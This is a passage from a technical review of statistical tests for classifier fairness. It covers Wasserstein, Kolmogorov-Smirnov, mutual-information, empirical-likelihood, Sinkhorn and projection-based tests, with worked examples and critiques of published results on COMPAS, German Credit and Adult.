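Two finite samples from the same distribution almost never have identical curves, so the measured distance is positive even for a fair classifier. If men's and women's scores are both uniform between 0 and 1, W₁ averages about 0.12 for 20 men and 10 women, and about 0.012 for 2,000 men and 1,000 women. A reported distance of 0.12 would therefore be strong evidence of group dependence in the larger sample but no evidence of it in the smaller one.

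Published tables do not always distinguish a distance from a test result. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the scores of racial groups on income data. A column labeled as KS p-values gives 0.338, 0.282 and 0.216 for three pairs of groups whose Wasserstein distances are 0.256, 0.209 and 0.143. These values are almost certainly KS statistics, because p-values would normally fall as the distance grows, but these rise, and the paper treats values below 0.05 as the absence of a violation.

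If scores are continuous and the groups have the same distribution, the sampling distribution of the KS statistic does not depend on what that shared distribution is. In large samples, the cutoff at the 0.05 level is about 1.36 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), or 0.053 for 2,000 men and 1,000 women. This cutoff already accounts for the search over thresholds. At a single threshold fixed in advance, with half of the people approved, a gap of 0.038 would be significant at the same level.

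Searching every threshold reduces power most at the ends of the score range. The gap varies much less by chance there than in the middle, but the KS cutoff is the same everywhere. Suppose a lender approves only the top scores, which belong to 4% of the 2,000 men and 1% of the 1,000 women. The two-proportion test gives z = 4.5, which is very strong evidence of a difference. But if no other threshold has a larger gap, the KS test does not reject, because the gap of 0.03 is below the cutoff of 0.053. An auditor who knows the threshold in advance should test the gap there directly.

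The Anderson-Darling test reduces this problem by giving more weight to differences in the tails. *Error Parity Fairness* (2022) uses it to compare the errors of regression models across groups. The paper counts a system as fair whenever the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, but that result does not justify the conclusion when the sample is small.

No single cutoff for W₁ works for every dataset, because its distribution under equality depends on the scores, but a permutation test can be used to compute a cutoff for each dataset. The test is exact because its null hypothesis is that the two score distributions are equal, so it avoids the miscalibration that DiCiccio and colleagues found for false negative rates. It also works when many scores are tied.

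Ferrara uses a classifier two-sample test instead of a distance. A second model predicts each person's group from the score, and the test checks whether it ranks members of one group above members of the other more often than chance. The second model must be flexible enough to learn more than whether one group tends to score higher. In the example, a model can separate the groups perfectly by learning that extreme scores indicate men. A model that only learns that higher scores indicate men does no better than chance, because a random man outscores a random woman exactly half of the time.

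Large-sample theory is another option. In *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost*, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018) study distances that raise each movement to a power p greater than 1 before averaging. They prove that the estimated cost is approximately normal when the two distributions differ. When the distributions are the same, the variance in the formula is zero, so the approximation is useless. For W₁, which has p = 1, the limit under equality exists but is not normal.

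They therefore reverse the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the distance is at least a tolerance Δ₀, and the test rejects it if the estimate is far enough below Δ₀. Rejecting is evidence that the groups are similar, which an ordinary test cannot provide. In simulations with p = 2 and a true distance equal to the tolerance of 1, the test wrongly rejected in 7.4% of runs with samples of 50 and 5.1% with samples of 2,000. When the true distance was 0.9, it correctly rejected in 17% of runs with samples of 50 and 94% with samples of 2,000. The theorem requires score distributions without gaps, so it does not cover coarse scores such as the ten-point COMPAS scale.

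Choosing Δ₀ is the hard part. On Adult, del Barrio and colleagues gradually altered the features to make men's and women's data more alike, and recomputed the scores of a logistic regression. The ratio of approval rates reached 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark, once the squared distance with p = 2 fell below 0.00225 (a distance of about 0.047). This correspondence between distance and ratio applies only to that model and those alterations. In the example at the start, the p = 2 distance is 0.3, but the ratio of approval rates at a threshold of 0.5 is 1.

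### Standardized measures for risk scores

W₁ depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a developer replaces the scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 with 0.490, 0.495, 0.505 and 0.510. Everyone keeps the same rank, so a lender who adjusts the cutoff can make the same decisions, but W₁ falls from 0.3 to 0.005.

Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, remove this dependence by weighting each threshold by how common that score is:

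standardized distance = ∫ |F₁(t) − F₀(t)| f(t) dt

Here f is the density of scores in the whole population. Equivalently, one can replace each score with its percentile rank among all people and compute W₁ on the ranks. If the groups are equally large, the distance in the example is 0.25 both before and after the developer's change. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the result unchanged, so it is the same whether a logistic regression outputs probabilities or log-odds. The KS statistic is also unchanged by such transformations.

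The standardized distance is the approval gap expected when the cutoff is a randomly chosen person's score. Becker and colleagues apply it to everyone for statistical parity, to people with positive labels for equal opportunity, and separately to people with positive and negative labels for equalized odds. They also report what share of the distance is to each group's disadvantage.

They present the measure as a way to compare models and populations directly, but its maximum depends on the share of the population being measured. Their bound on the distance among people with positive labels is 1 − w/2, where w is the share of the population with positive labels. On Adult, about a quarter of people are high earners, so the maximum is about 0.88 for high earners and 0.62 for low earners. For statistical parity, which covers the whole population, the maximum is 0.5, even if the groups' scores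 do not overlap.

### Results on COMPAS, German Credit and Adult

Becker and colleagues tested these distances with 1,000 permutations. They reversed the COMPAS scores so that a high score is favorable in all three datasets. A positive label means not reoffending in COMPAS, being a good credit risk in German Credit, and having a high income in Adult. They compared Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and women and men in the other two datasets.

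| Dataset and model | Distance among positives | p-value | Distance among negatives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score | 0.161 | < 0.01 | 0.154 | < 0.01 |
| German Credit, logistic regression with sex | 0.083 | 0.04 | 0.092 | 0.09 |
| German Credit, logistic regression without sex | 0.048 | 0.32 | 0.025 | 0.99 |
| Adult, logistic regression with sex | 0.107 | < 0.01 | 0.164 | < 0.01 |
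| Adult, logistic regression without sex | 0.069 | < 0.01 | 0.121 | < 0.01 |
| Adult, XGBoost with sex | 0.057 | < 0.01 | 0.143 | < 0.01 |

The COMPAS result is the clearest. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were less likely than white defendants to score above a given cutoff, by 16 percentage points on average across cutoffs, and the difference did not favor them at any cutoff. Calibration, meaning how often people with the same score have a positive label, differed by only 0.034 between the groups (p = 0.30).

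The German Credit results, from models tested on only 300 people, are much weaker. With sex as an input, 99% of the distance among good risks was to women's disadvantage. Without it, 93% was to their advantage, but the distance was 0.048 with a p-value of 0.32, so chance could easily have produced it. Becker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this model mostly favors women. Even the p-value of 0.04 for the model that uses sex is weak evidence, because it comes from one of eight measures tested on that model, and the unstandardized version of the same distance has a p-value of 0.13.

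German Credit also shows that a distance can be misleading without a test. Its calibration differences, 0.291 and 0.299, were the largest standardized values in the study, but their p-values were 0.35 and 0.26. Becker and colleagues divided the scores into 50 bins, which leaves an average of six people per bin before separating men from women.

On Adult, with nearly 10,000 test records, every p-value is below 0.01, so only the sizes of the distances are useful for comparing models. Removing sex from the logistic regression reduced both distances, but almost all of the remaining distance was still to women's disadvantage. XGBoost had the smallest distance among high earners but not among low earners. Without confidence intervals, it is hard to know whether its lead over the logistic regression without sex (0.057 against 0.069) is more than noise.

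Standardizing also changed which kind of error differed more between the sexes on Adult. For the logistic regression, the unstandardized distances were 0.161 among high earners and 0.118 among low earners, while the standardized ones were 0.107 and 0.164. Most people in Adult have low scores, so the standardized measure gives low thresholds more weight. Neither weighting reflects how a particular lender would use the scores. If a lender will only consider thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, the gaps in that range are the ones that matter.

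Becker and colleagues contrasted their measures with the common practice of comparing groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. For the same Adult model, the women's curve was better than the men's over 98% of the area between them. Yet women had lower true and false positive rates at every shared threshold. A group's ROC curve depends only on how the classifier orders people within that group, so lowering every woman's score by the same amount would not change the women's curve. If both distances in the table are zero, the groups' ROC curves must coincide, but the curves can also coincide when the distances are not both zero.

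### Training a model to reduce the distance

Later work has mostly used these distances as penalties during training. In credit scoring, *findr* (2026) adds the W₁ distance between groups' scores to the training objective, with versions for statistical parity and equalized odds.

Jin and colleagues had already found that the choice of penalty matters. For an ordinary neural network on Adult, the area between the curves for men and women was 0.189 and the largest gap was 0.366. Penalizing the area reduced these to 0.078 and 0.212, while penalizing the largest gap reduced them to 0.061 and 0.115. Average precision was 76.8% for the ordinary network, 74.2% with the area penalty, and 73.9% with the largest-gap penalty.

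A penalty computed from a sample can also lead training to the wrong model. Le (2026) proves in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* that, with enough data, the points where training on a sampled penalty can settle are close to those for the whole population. The proof covers the squared distance with smooth models but not W₁, the distance that *findr* uses. In simple examples where both the cost and the model had kinks, Le found that the sampled objective consistently had a local minimum that the population objective lacked.

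## Measures based on entropy

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart two groups' scores lie. Entropy depends only on probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision with approval probability p, it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of a binary decision is 0 when the decision is certain and reaches its maximum when both outcomes are equally likely (p = 0.5). This maximum is 0.693 nats using natural logarithms, or 1 bit using base-2 logarithms.

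Researchers attach the word "entropic" to several fairness measures that have little else in common, and only some of them come with a test.

| Measure | What it describes | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much a person's group reveals about the decision or score | Chi-squared for decisions, permutation for scores |
| Empirical likelihood | How much the sample must be reweighted to become fair | Chi-squared |
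| Sinkhorn divergence | A smoothed transport distance between the groups' scores | Descriptive unless the auditor adds a permutation test |
| Generalized entropy index | How unequally a classifier's errors benefit people | Descriptive |
| Quantitative individual discrimination | How many bits of protected information affect one person's score | Descriptive |

### Mutual information and the G statistic

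The mutual information between the decision D and the group A is the average drop in uncertainty about the decision once the group is known:

I(D; A) = H(D) − H(D | A)

The mutual information between D and A is zero only if they are independent, so zero mutual information is the same condition as statistical parity, as *InfoFair* (2021) notes. In the invented table of 3,000 people, the overall approval rate is 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.4506 nats. The approval rate is 0.20 for men and 0.10 for women, which gives entropies of 0.5004 and 0.3251 nats. The average of these two entropies, weighted by each group's share of the sample, is 0.4420 nats. The mutual information is the overall entropy minus this average, which is 0.0086 nats.

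This number leads directly to a test. Suppose each group has its own approval rate. The rates that make the observed decisions most probable are the observed ones, and the logarithm of that probability is −N·H(D | A), where N is the number of people. If both groups must share one rate, the best achievable value is −N·H(D). The likelihood-ratio statistic G is twice the difference:

G = 2N · [H(D) − H(D | A)] = 2N · I(D; A)

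For the table, G = 6,000 × 0.0086 = 51.6, and Pearson's statistic is 48.0. Under statistical parity, both approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With more than two groups or possible decisions, the degrees of freedom are (groups − 1) × (decisions − 1). The sample of 30 people has the same rates and therefore the same mutual information, but its G is 0.52, with a p-value of 0.47.

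For equalized odds, the auditor computes G separately for people with positive labels and people with negative labels, then adds the results. In the table with labels, this gives 3.6 + 9.5 = 13.0 (summed before rounding) on two degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.0015. The joint z test gave 12.7.

As an effect size, mutual information is harder to read than a gap in approval rates. For small gaps it is roughly

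I ≈ w(1 − w) · gap² / [2p(1 − p)]

where w is one group's share of the sample and p the overall approval rate. Halving the gap therefore cuts the mutual information to about a quarter. The group's size matters as well. If women were 1% of the sample instead of a third, the same approval rates of 0.20 and 0.10 would give only 0.0004 nats. A value near zero can hide a large disadvantage for a small group.

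Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015), in the paper on their auditing package *FairTest*, divide mutual information by the smaller of the two variables' entropies, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The invented table scores 0.019 on this scale. On half of the Adult data, they report confidence intervals of 0.038 to 0.054 for sex and income and 0.006 to 0.014 for race and income. These intervals measure association with the incomes recorded in the census, not with a classifier's predictions. In the census data, 30% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000.

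The same paper gives an example of an association that is statistically significant but very small. In a simulated store-pricing scheme with 494,436 customers, about 6% of people in each of the lower-income and higher-income groups paid the higher price. The p-value was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the interval for normalized mutual information was 0.0001 to 0.0005.

### Why estimates from scores are biased

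A sample estimate of mutual information cannot be negative, so even a fair classifier gets a positive value on average. If decisions are independent of group, the average of G is about equal to its degrees of freedom, which is 1 for two groups and a yes-or-no decision. The estimate is G/(2N), so its average is about 1/(2N). This is 0.00017 nats for 3,000 people and 0.017 nats for 30, the latter about twice the value observed in the sample of 30.

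Continuous scores make the problem much worse. Suppose an auditor sorts the scores of 3,000 people into 50 bins. With 49 degrees of freedom, the estimate for a fair classifier would average about 49/6,000 = 0.0082 nats, almost as much as the real disparity in the table. If every score is different and gets its own bin, each bin identifies one person and therefore that person's group. The estimate then equals the entropy of A, 0.64 nats here, however fair the classifier is. Wider bins reduce the bias but can hide real differences within a bin.

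Some estimators avoid bins. The one in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses distances between neighboring data points. To check stability, the paper resamples the test data 1,000 times and, for one model on Adult, reports an average estimate of 0.212 with a standard deviation of 0.020. The standard deviation measures how much the estimate varies but not whether it is biased. Resampling with replacement also creates duplicate records, whose zero distances can push a nearest-neighbor estimate upward.

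*Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) estimates the dependence between score and group by training a second classifier to predict the group from the score, then comparing its predicted probabilities with the groups' overall shares. Overfitting inflates this estimate if the auditor evaluates the second classifier on its training records. On fresh records, the estimate is too low on average because an imperfect classifier misses some of the dependence.

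A permutation test accounts for all of these biases, provided that the auditor recomputes the estimate after each shuffle with the same bins or the same training procedure. The test is exact, as it is for the Wasserstein distance. Published comparisons often omit it. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, used a neural network to estimate the mutual information between sex and the vectors that a model computes from Adult records. They found 0.01 to 0.08 for their own method and 0.28 to 0.63 for two earlier ones, but without a shuffled baseline, readers cannot tell whether 0.01 differs from zero. *MIFair* (2026), which uses mutual information to train fairer models, reports the mean of five runs on Adult with different random seeds. That mean alone does not show how much the results would vary with a different sample of people.

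When the estimate can be trusted, mutual information has a practical use: it limits the gap at every threshold. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, no decision based on the score can have an approval gap larger than

√[ I / (2w(1 − w)) ]

where I is the mutual information between score and group, in nats. Applied to the decisions in the table, the limit is 0.14, compared with an actual gap of 0.10. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, prove another bound of this kind from the entropy of the group given the data that a decision-maker receives. Theirs is weak when the groups differ in size. If a third of people are women, it never falls below 0.5, even when the mutual information is zero.

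Mutual information can also take legitimate reasons for a decision into account. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a statistic for how much information the protected attributes add once a set of admissible features is known, and applies it to the census income data. The result depends heavily on which features are admitted. If family relationship is one of them, sex can add almost nothing for anyone recorded as "husband" or "wife", and a classifier that relies on relationship looks fair. The paper therefore advises against admitting relationship.

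### Reweighting the sample until it is fair

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much a distribution P differs from another distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

An auditor can use this divergence to measure how far the sample is from a fair one. Every record starts with the same weight. The auditor then changes the weights as little as possible, as measured by the divergence, until the weighted sample satisfies the fairness criterion.

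In the invented table, the closest fair weights for statistical parity give both groups an approval rate of 1/6, so the 400 approved men count as 333 and the 100 approved women as 167. Each approved man gets a weight of 0.83 and each approved woman 1.67, while refused men get 1.04 and refused women 0.93. The divergence between the original and the reweighted sample is 0.0086 nats, which equals the mutual information, so multiplying it by 2N gives G.

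The advantage of this approach is that it also works for scores, errors and other quantities for which there is no small table of counts. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, compare a group's average of some metric M with a target θ. Let gᵢ = Mᵢ − θ for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The auditor chooses weights pᵢ that add up to 1, satisfy Σ pᵢgᵢ = 0, and have the largest possible product. Maximizing the product is the same as minimizing the divergence from equal weights. Solving with a Lagrange multiplier λ gives

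pᵢ = 1 / [n(1 + λgᵢ)]

where n is the number of records and λ is the value for which Σ pᵢgᵢ = 0. The empirical likelihood statistic is

ℓ = −2 Σ ln(npᵢ) = 2 Σ ln(1 + λgᵢ)

Its chi-squared limit comes from a short approximation. Let ḡ be the average of the gᵢ and s² the average of their squares. When the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, λ is close to ḡ/s², and expanding the logarithm gives

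ℓ ≈ n ḡ² / s²

This statistic is the square of the ratio of an average to its standard error. It approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, by the central limit theorem. If the auditor tests m groups together, the distribution has m degrees of freedom. The auditor doesn't need to supply a formula for the variance because the weights account for it.

In simulations with 2,000 records and two groups, the 95% confidence regions of Tang and colleagues contained the true values 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an existing bootstrap method. The speed advantage they report belongs mostly to a variant that measures the change in weights by squared distance and has a closed-form solution. For ten groups and 4,000 records, the simulation took about 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 with ordinary empirical likelihood and 2 seconds with the variant. The variant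 was less accurate in smaller samples, with coverage of 91.3% for ten groups and 2,000 records. (The preprint's formula for it lacks a factor of n². Without that factor the statistic shrinks to zero as the sample grows.)

Reweighting cannot create outcomes that are missing from the sample. The classifier refused the two girls in the Adult example, so no weights give them an approval rate above zero, and the statistic is infinite. Empirical likelihood is no better than the Wald test for groups this small.

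A more serious problem is that the chi-squared limit does not hold in general when the target is itself an estimate, such as another group's average, because the statistic treats the uncertain target as known. Tang and colleagues state that the limit still holds if the auditor plugs in an ordinary sample estimate, but their simulations could not test this because they fixed the target at zero.

It matters in their analysis of COMPAS. They examine predictive parity, which requires that a high-risk label be equally often correct in each group, and count scores of 5 or more as high-risk. Their 95% interval for the gap between Black and white defendants is 0.018 to 0.058, which excludes zero. In the data that ProPublica released, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants with such scores reoffended, as did 505 of 854 white defendants, so the gap is 0.038. Using only the Black defendants' sampling error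 gives a standard error of 0.0104 and almost exactly the published interval. Including the white defendants' error raises it to 0.0198, and the interval becomes −0.0003 to 0.077. The evidence for a gap is therefore borderline. (If the gap is real, a high-risk label was correct slightly more often for Black defendants.)

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, builds a tolerance test on empirical likelihood and adds the condition that the target's error be much smaller than ordinary sampling error. An auditor who compares two groups in one sample can avoid the problem by letting the weights adjust both groups at once, as in the invented table. Another family of tests keeps the weights fixed and moves the records instead.

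### Entropy-regularized transport and the Sinkhorn divergence

For single scores, sorting gives the exact Wasserstein distance. When each person has a vector of several numbers, the calculation is much slower, and researchers often add an entropy term to simplify it. Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints*, who study fair matching rather than classifiers, use the standard objective:

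OT_ε(μ, η) = minimum over π of [ average of c(x, y) under π + ε · KL(π ‖ μ ⊗ η) ]

Here μ and η are the two groups' distributions, c(x, y) is the cost of moving x to y, and π is a plan that pairs the two groups' probability mass. The product plan μ ⊗ η pairs people at random. The divergence in the second term is the mutual information between the two members of a pair, so the objective favors plans in which one member reveals little about the other.

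As the regularization strength ε approaches 0, the result approaches the ordinary transport cost, and as ε grows, the plan approaches random pairing. Any positive ε gives a unique plan that varies smoothly with the data, which helps when a developer uses the cost in training. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the plan by starting from a matrix with entries exp(−c/ε) and rescaling its rows and columns in turn until they have the required totals.

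A drawback of regularization is that the objective is no longer zero between identical samples. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women score 0.1 and the others score 0.9. The ordinary distance is 0. With c equal to the absolute difference between scores and ε = 0.4, the regularized plan pairs 12% of the mass across the two scores, and the objective is 0.23. An auditor who read this value as a disparity would wrongly report bias in a classifier that treats the groups identically.

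The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts what each group would cost against itself:

S_ε(μ, η) = OT_ε(μ, η) − ½ OT_ε(μ, μ) − ½ OT_ε(η, η)

If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel. In the earlier example, where men score 0.1 or 0.9 and women 0.4 or 0.6, the three costs at ε = 0.4 are 0.388, 0.226 and 0.088. The divergence is 0.23, while the unregularized distance is 0.3. The uncorrected cost for the identical groups was also 0.23, so without the subtraction, a fair classifier could get the same value as an unfair one.

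Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness*, had the same difficulty with a smoothed cost of moving a classifier's scores to fair ones. They subtract the cost of a relaxed problem, which allows as much unfairness as the classifier already has. For a fair classifier the two problems are the same, so the difference is zero. They use this difference to penalize unfairness during training, so they do not need a null distribution.

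An auditor needs a cutoff because the subtraction removes the offset caused by smoothing but leaves sampling noise. The cutoff has to come from a permutation test, as it does for the Wasserstein distance. The auditor should fix ε beforehand and report it, since the same data give different values for different ε.

### Generalized entropy indices

Economists developed generalized entropy indices to measure income inequality. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, credit Speicher and colleagues with the proposal to apply them to classifiers by replacing income with a benefit:

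b = D − Y + 1

A correct decision has a benefit of 1, a mistaken approval 2 and a mistaken refusal 0. If μ is the average benefit, the index for a parameter α other than 0 or 1 is

I_α = [1 / (nα(α − 1))] · Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

For α = 1 the formula becomes the Theil index, the average of (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ). A larger α gives more weight to inequality among people with high benefits. The index is zero only when everyone has the same benefit, and it is the exact sum of a within-group part and a between-group part. The between-group part is the index that would result if everyone received their group's average benefit.

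The between-group part can be zero even when outcomes differ across groups, as it is for the classifier in the table with labels, which failed the tests of statistical parity and equalized odds. Among the 2,000 men there are 120 mistaken approvals and 120 mistaken refusals, and among the 1,000 women there are 40 of each. The two kinds of mistake offset each other in the average, although they happen to different people, so the average benefit is exactly 1 in both groups. With α = 2 the whole index is 0.053, all of it within groups.

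The between-group part is zero whenever the approval rate minus the rate of positive labels is the same in each group. An auditor could test that condition by comparing average benefits with Welch's test. Jin, Gim and colleagues rescale the benefit so that even a mistaken refusal counts for at least 1, and prove that the sample index is then close to the population index when the sample is large enough. This result supports using the index as a training constraint but doesn't provide a p-value. Testing whether the full index is zero would be pointless in most audits, because a classifier that makes any mistakes will almost always have unequal benefits.

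### Bits of protected information in one prediction

Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, measure discrimination against one individual at a time. Their tool, DICE, takes a record and holds all unprotected features fixed. It then runs the network on every combination of protected values, m in total, and puts nearly equal scores in the same class. If there are k classes, with n₁, …, n_k combinations in them, the two versions of quantitative individual discrimination are

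Q₁ = log₂ m − Σ (nⱼ/m) log₂ nⱼ (Shannon entropy)

Q_∞ = log₂ k (min-entropy)

Q₁ is the mutual information between the protected values and the score class for that record, assuming every combination of protected values is equally likely. Both versions are 0 when the protected values make no difference to the score class.

Q₁ and Q_∞ can rank people differently. Suppose there are 16 combinations of sex, race and age. For one person, the scores divide these combinations into four classes of 4, and both measures are 2 bits. For another, the classes contain 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 combinations, so Q₁ is lower, at 1.875 bits, but Q_∞ is higher, at 2.32 bits. Monjezi and colleagues prefer Q_∞ for choosing which cases developers should examine first, because it picks out the more intricate dependence.

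DICE searches for records with high values, using the network's gradients to choose each change. One-hour searches on networks trained on ten datasets gave results such as these:

| Dataset | Combinations of protected values | Maximum bits | Q_∞ | Q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90 | 5.3 | 4.05 | 2.64 |
| Bank marketing | 9 | 3.2 | 2.25 | 1.98 |
| Default credit | 12 | 3.6 | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| COMPAS | 12 | 3.6 | 1.81 | 1.40 |
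| German Credit | 16 | 4.0 | 1.61 | 1.10 |

The maximum for Adult is 5.3 bits instead of log₂ 90 = 6.5 because the tolerance of 0.025 allows at most 40 score classes. The 4.05 bits are evidently an average over the cases the search produced, since the largest number of classes it found, about 36, corresponds to 5.2 bits.

These figures describe records that DICE constructed to be as bad as possible, so they are not estimates for any population of applicants. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the records may be unrealistic, because changing only someone's age can produce a person who could not exist. The network gives the same scores each time it is run, so no p-value is needed to show that it responds to protected values at a given record. But a search that finds no such record does not prove that none exists.

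The measure also requires the network to receive the protected attributes as inputs. If a developer deletes those columns, every record scores 0 bits, even if proxies for them remain. The rule described at the beginning, which approves everyone who works more than 50 hours a week, would therefore get a perfect result despite its unequal approval rates.

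## Tests based on the nearest fair distribution

Reweighting changes only how much each record counts. In a projection test, the auditor instead keeps the weights fixed and calculates how far people's features would have to move for the classifier to become fair. A refused person can then count as approved if a change in her features would move her past the threshold.

Taskesen and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the population belongs to the set of distributions of features, group and label under which the classifier is fair. A finite sample almost never belongs to this set, so the auditor finds the fair distribution closest to the sample in Wasserstein distance and rejects the null hypothesis if that distance is too large to be due to chance. The distance here is between the whole sample and an altered, fair version of it, rather than between men's and women's scores as it was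 earlier.

Moving a person from (x, a, y) to (x′, a′, y′) costs

c = ‖x − x′‖ + ∞ · |a − a′| + ∞ · |y − y′|

The infinite terms forbid any change of group or label. Without them, relabeling a few people might be the smallest change that makes the distribution fair. They also simplify the calculation. Because the numbers of men and women with each label stay the same, the group rates have fixed denominators, and fairness becomes a linear condition on the altered distribution. The auditor must therefore trust the recorded groups and labels completely. Taskesen and colleagues also assume that no values are missing.

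### A test for average scores

A decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which makes the distance hard to analyze. Taskesen and colleagues avoid the jump by testing a smoother criterion, probabilistic equal opportunity, which requires equal average scores among people with positive labels:

E[h(X) | A = 1, Y = 1] = E[h(X) | A = 0, Y = 1]

Their test covers logistic classifiers, whose score is h(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·x)), where β is the vector of coefficients. The statistic uses squared distances. The auditor minimizes the average squared movement, subject to equal average scores after the move. This looks like a search over all possible distributions, but a Lagrange multiplier γ, which acts as a price on the remaining gap, reduces it to

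R = max over γ of (1/N) Σ min over x of [ ‖x − xᵢ‖² + γλᵢ h(x) ]

The sum runs over people with positive labels. The weight λᵢ is N divided by the number of positive-label men if person i is a man, and −N divided by the number of positive-label women if person i is a woman. For a given γ, the auditor can solve each person's problem separately.

Each of these problems involves as many variables as there are features, and for a general classifier it can be intractable. For a logistic classifier with ordinary Euclidean distance, the score depends on x only through β·x, so the cheapest move is along β:

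xᵢ → xᵢ − kᵢγλᵢβ

Setting the derivative to zero gives kᵢ = h(1 − h)/2 at the new position. Since h(1 − h) is at most 1/4, kᵢ lies between 0 and 1/8, and a grid search over that interval finds it. The outer problem is concave in γ, so a simple one-dimensional search solves it.

Taskesen and colleagues call the altered sample the most favorable distribution. Only the data points for people with positive labels move, because the criterion doesn't depend on anyone else. Points for men and women move in opposite directions because λᵢ has opposite signs for them, and points for the smaller group tend to move further. The solution need not be unique.

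Suppose an audit sample has 100 men and 100 women, all with positive labels, and the men's average score is 0.05 higher. Suppose β has length 1 and h(1 − h) is about 0.2 for everyone, so moving one unit along β changes a score by about 0.2. The smallest change that closes the gap moves each man down 0.125 along β and each woman up 0.125, which shifts each group's average score by 0.025. R is 0.125² = 0.0156, and the test statistic N·R is 3.1.

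### Calibrating the test of average scores

Under the null hypothesis, N·R approximately follows θ times a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, where

θ = (N × variance of the gap in average scores) / (average of λᵢ²‖∇h(xᵢ)‖² over the sample)

Here ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the features, and people with negative labels count as zero in the average. The auditor estimates θ by substituting sample quantities. (The published estimator contains two sums over the sample that need dividing by N.)

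Suppose scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group. Then θ is 0.09/0.16 = 0.56, and N·R/θ is 5.6, with a p-value of 0.018. Welch's test gives t = 0.05/0.0212 = 2.36, and t² is also 5.6.

For a small gap g, R is about g² divided by the denominator of θ. That denominator cancels when the auditor divides N·R by θ, leaving the squared gap divided by its variance. For a single gap in a large sample, the projection test therefore gives nearly the same p-value as Welch's test.

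The two approaches can differ when a criterion has several parts. The joint test of equalized odds described earlier gives both squared z values equal weight, while the projection test weights each by how far the data must move to close the corresponding gap. For probabilistic equalized odds, the squared projection distance is the sum of one term for people with positive labels and another for people with negative labels. Taskesen and colleagues state that the limiting distribution has no closed form, and they obtain the cutoff by solving an optimization problem for each of many random draws. But the two terms involve different people, so the limit reduces to a weighted sum of two independent chi-squared variables, which is much easier to simulate.

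### A test for yes-or-no decisions

Si and colleagues test the decisions themselves. To change a decision, a person has to cross the decision boundary, the set of records where the classifier switches between yes and no. Let dᵢ be the distance from person i to this boundary. For a linear classifier that approves when θ·x ≥ w, where θ now denotes the coefficients,

dᵢ = |θ·xᵢ − w| / ‖θ‖

with the length of θ measured in the norm dual to the one used for distance. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

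Anyone who has to move should go just across the boundary and no further. The auditor therefore only has to choose pᵢ, the share of person i's weight that crosses:

minimize (1/N) Σ pᵢdᵢ, with each pᵢ between 0 and 1, such that the groups' rates are equal after the moves

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even for several groups or criteria. Unlike the test for average scores, it uses unsquared distances.

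For a single gap, sorting is enough. Take five men and five women, of whom the classifier accepts four men and two women, with these distances to the boundary:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Women | 0.05, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 |

1. List the people whose change of decision would narrow the gap. These are the accepted men and the refused women. The woman at 0.05 and the man at 0.2 are close to the boundary, but flipping either would widen the gap.
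2. Rank them by how much each flip narrows the gap per unit of distance. The groups are the same size, so every flip narrows it by 0.2 and the nearest people come first.
3. Flip decisions in that order until the gap is zero, counting only part of the last person if a full flip would go too far.

The gap in acceptance rates is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so two flips close it. Refusing the man at 0.1 and accepting the woman at 0.3 brings both rates to 0.6. The projection distance is (0.1 + 0.3)/10 = 0.04, and the test statistic, N times that distance, is 0.4.

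The ranking changes when the groups differ in size. In the invented table of 2,000 men and 1,000 women, flipping one woman's outcome narrows the gap twice as much as flipping one man's, so a woman at distance 0.2 ranks equally with a man at distance 0.1.

### Why the density at the boundary matters

A statistic of 0.4 means little until the auditor knows how many people sit near the boundary. If many do, a gap is cheap to close, and even a large disparity gives a small distance. Let f be the density at zero of the signed distances, which are positive for accepted people and negative for refused ones. With two groups of equal size and a gap g in approval rates, the auditor needs Ng/2 flips. About Nfr useful people lie within a distance r of the boundary, so the flips reach out to r = g/(2f) and cover half that distance on average. The statistic is therefore about

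N · (projection distance) ≈ Ng² / (8f)

If f is 0.5 in the example, this gives 10 × 0.16/4 = 0.4, the same as the exact calculation.

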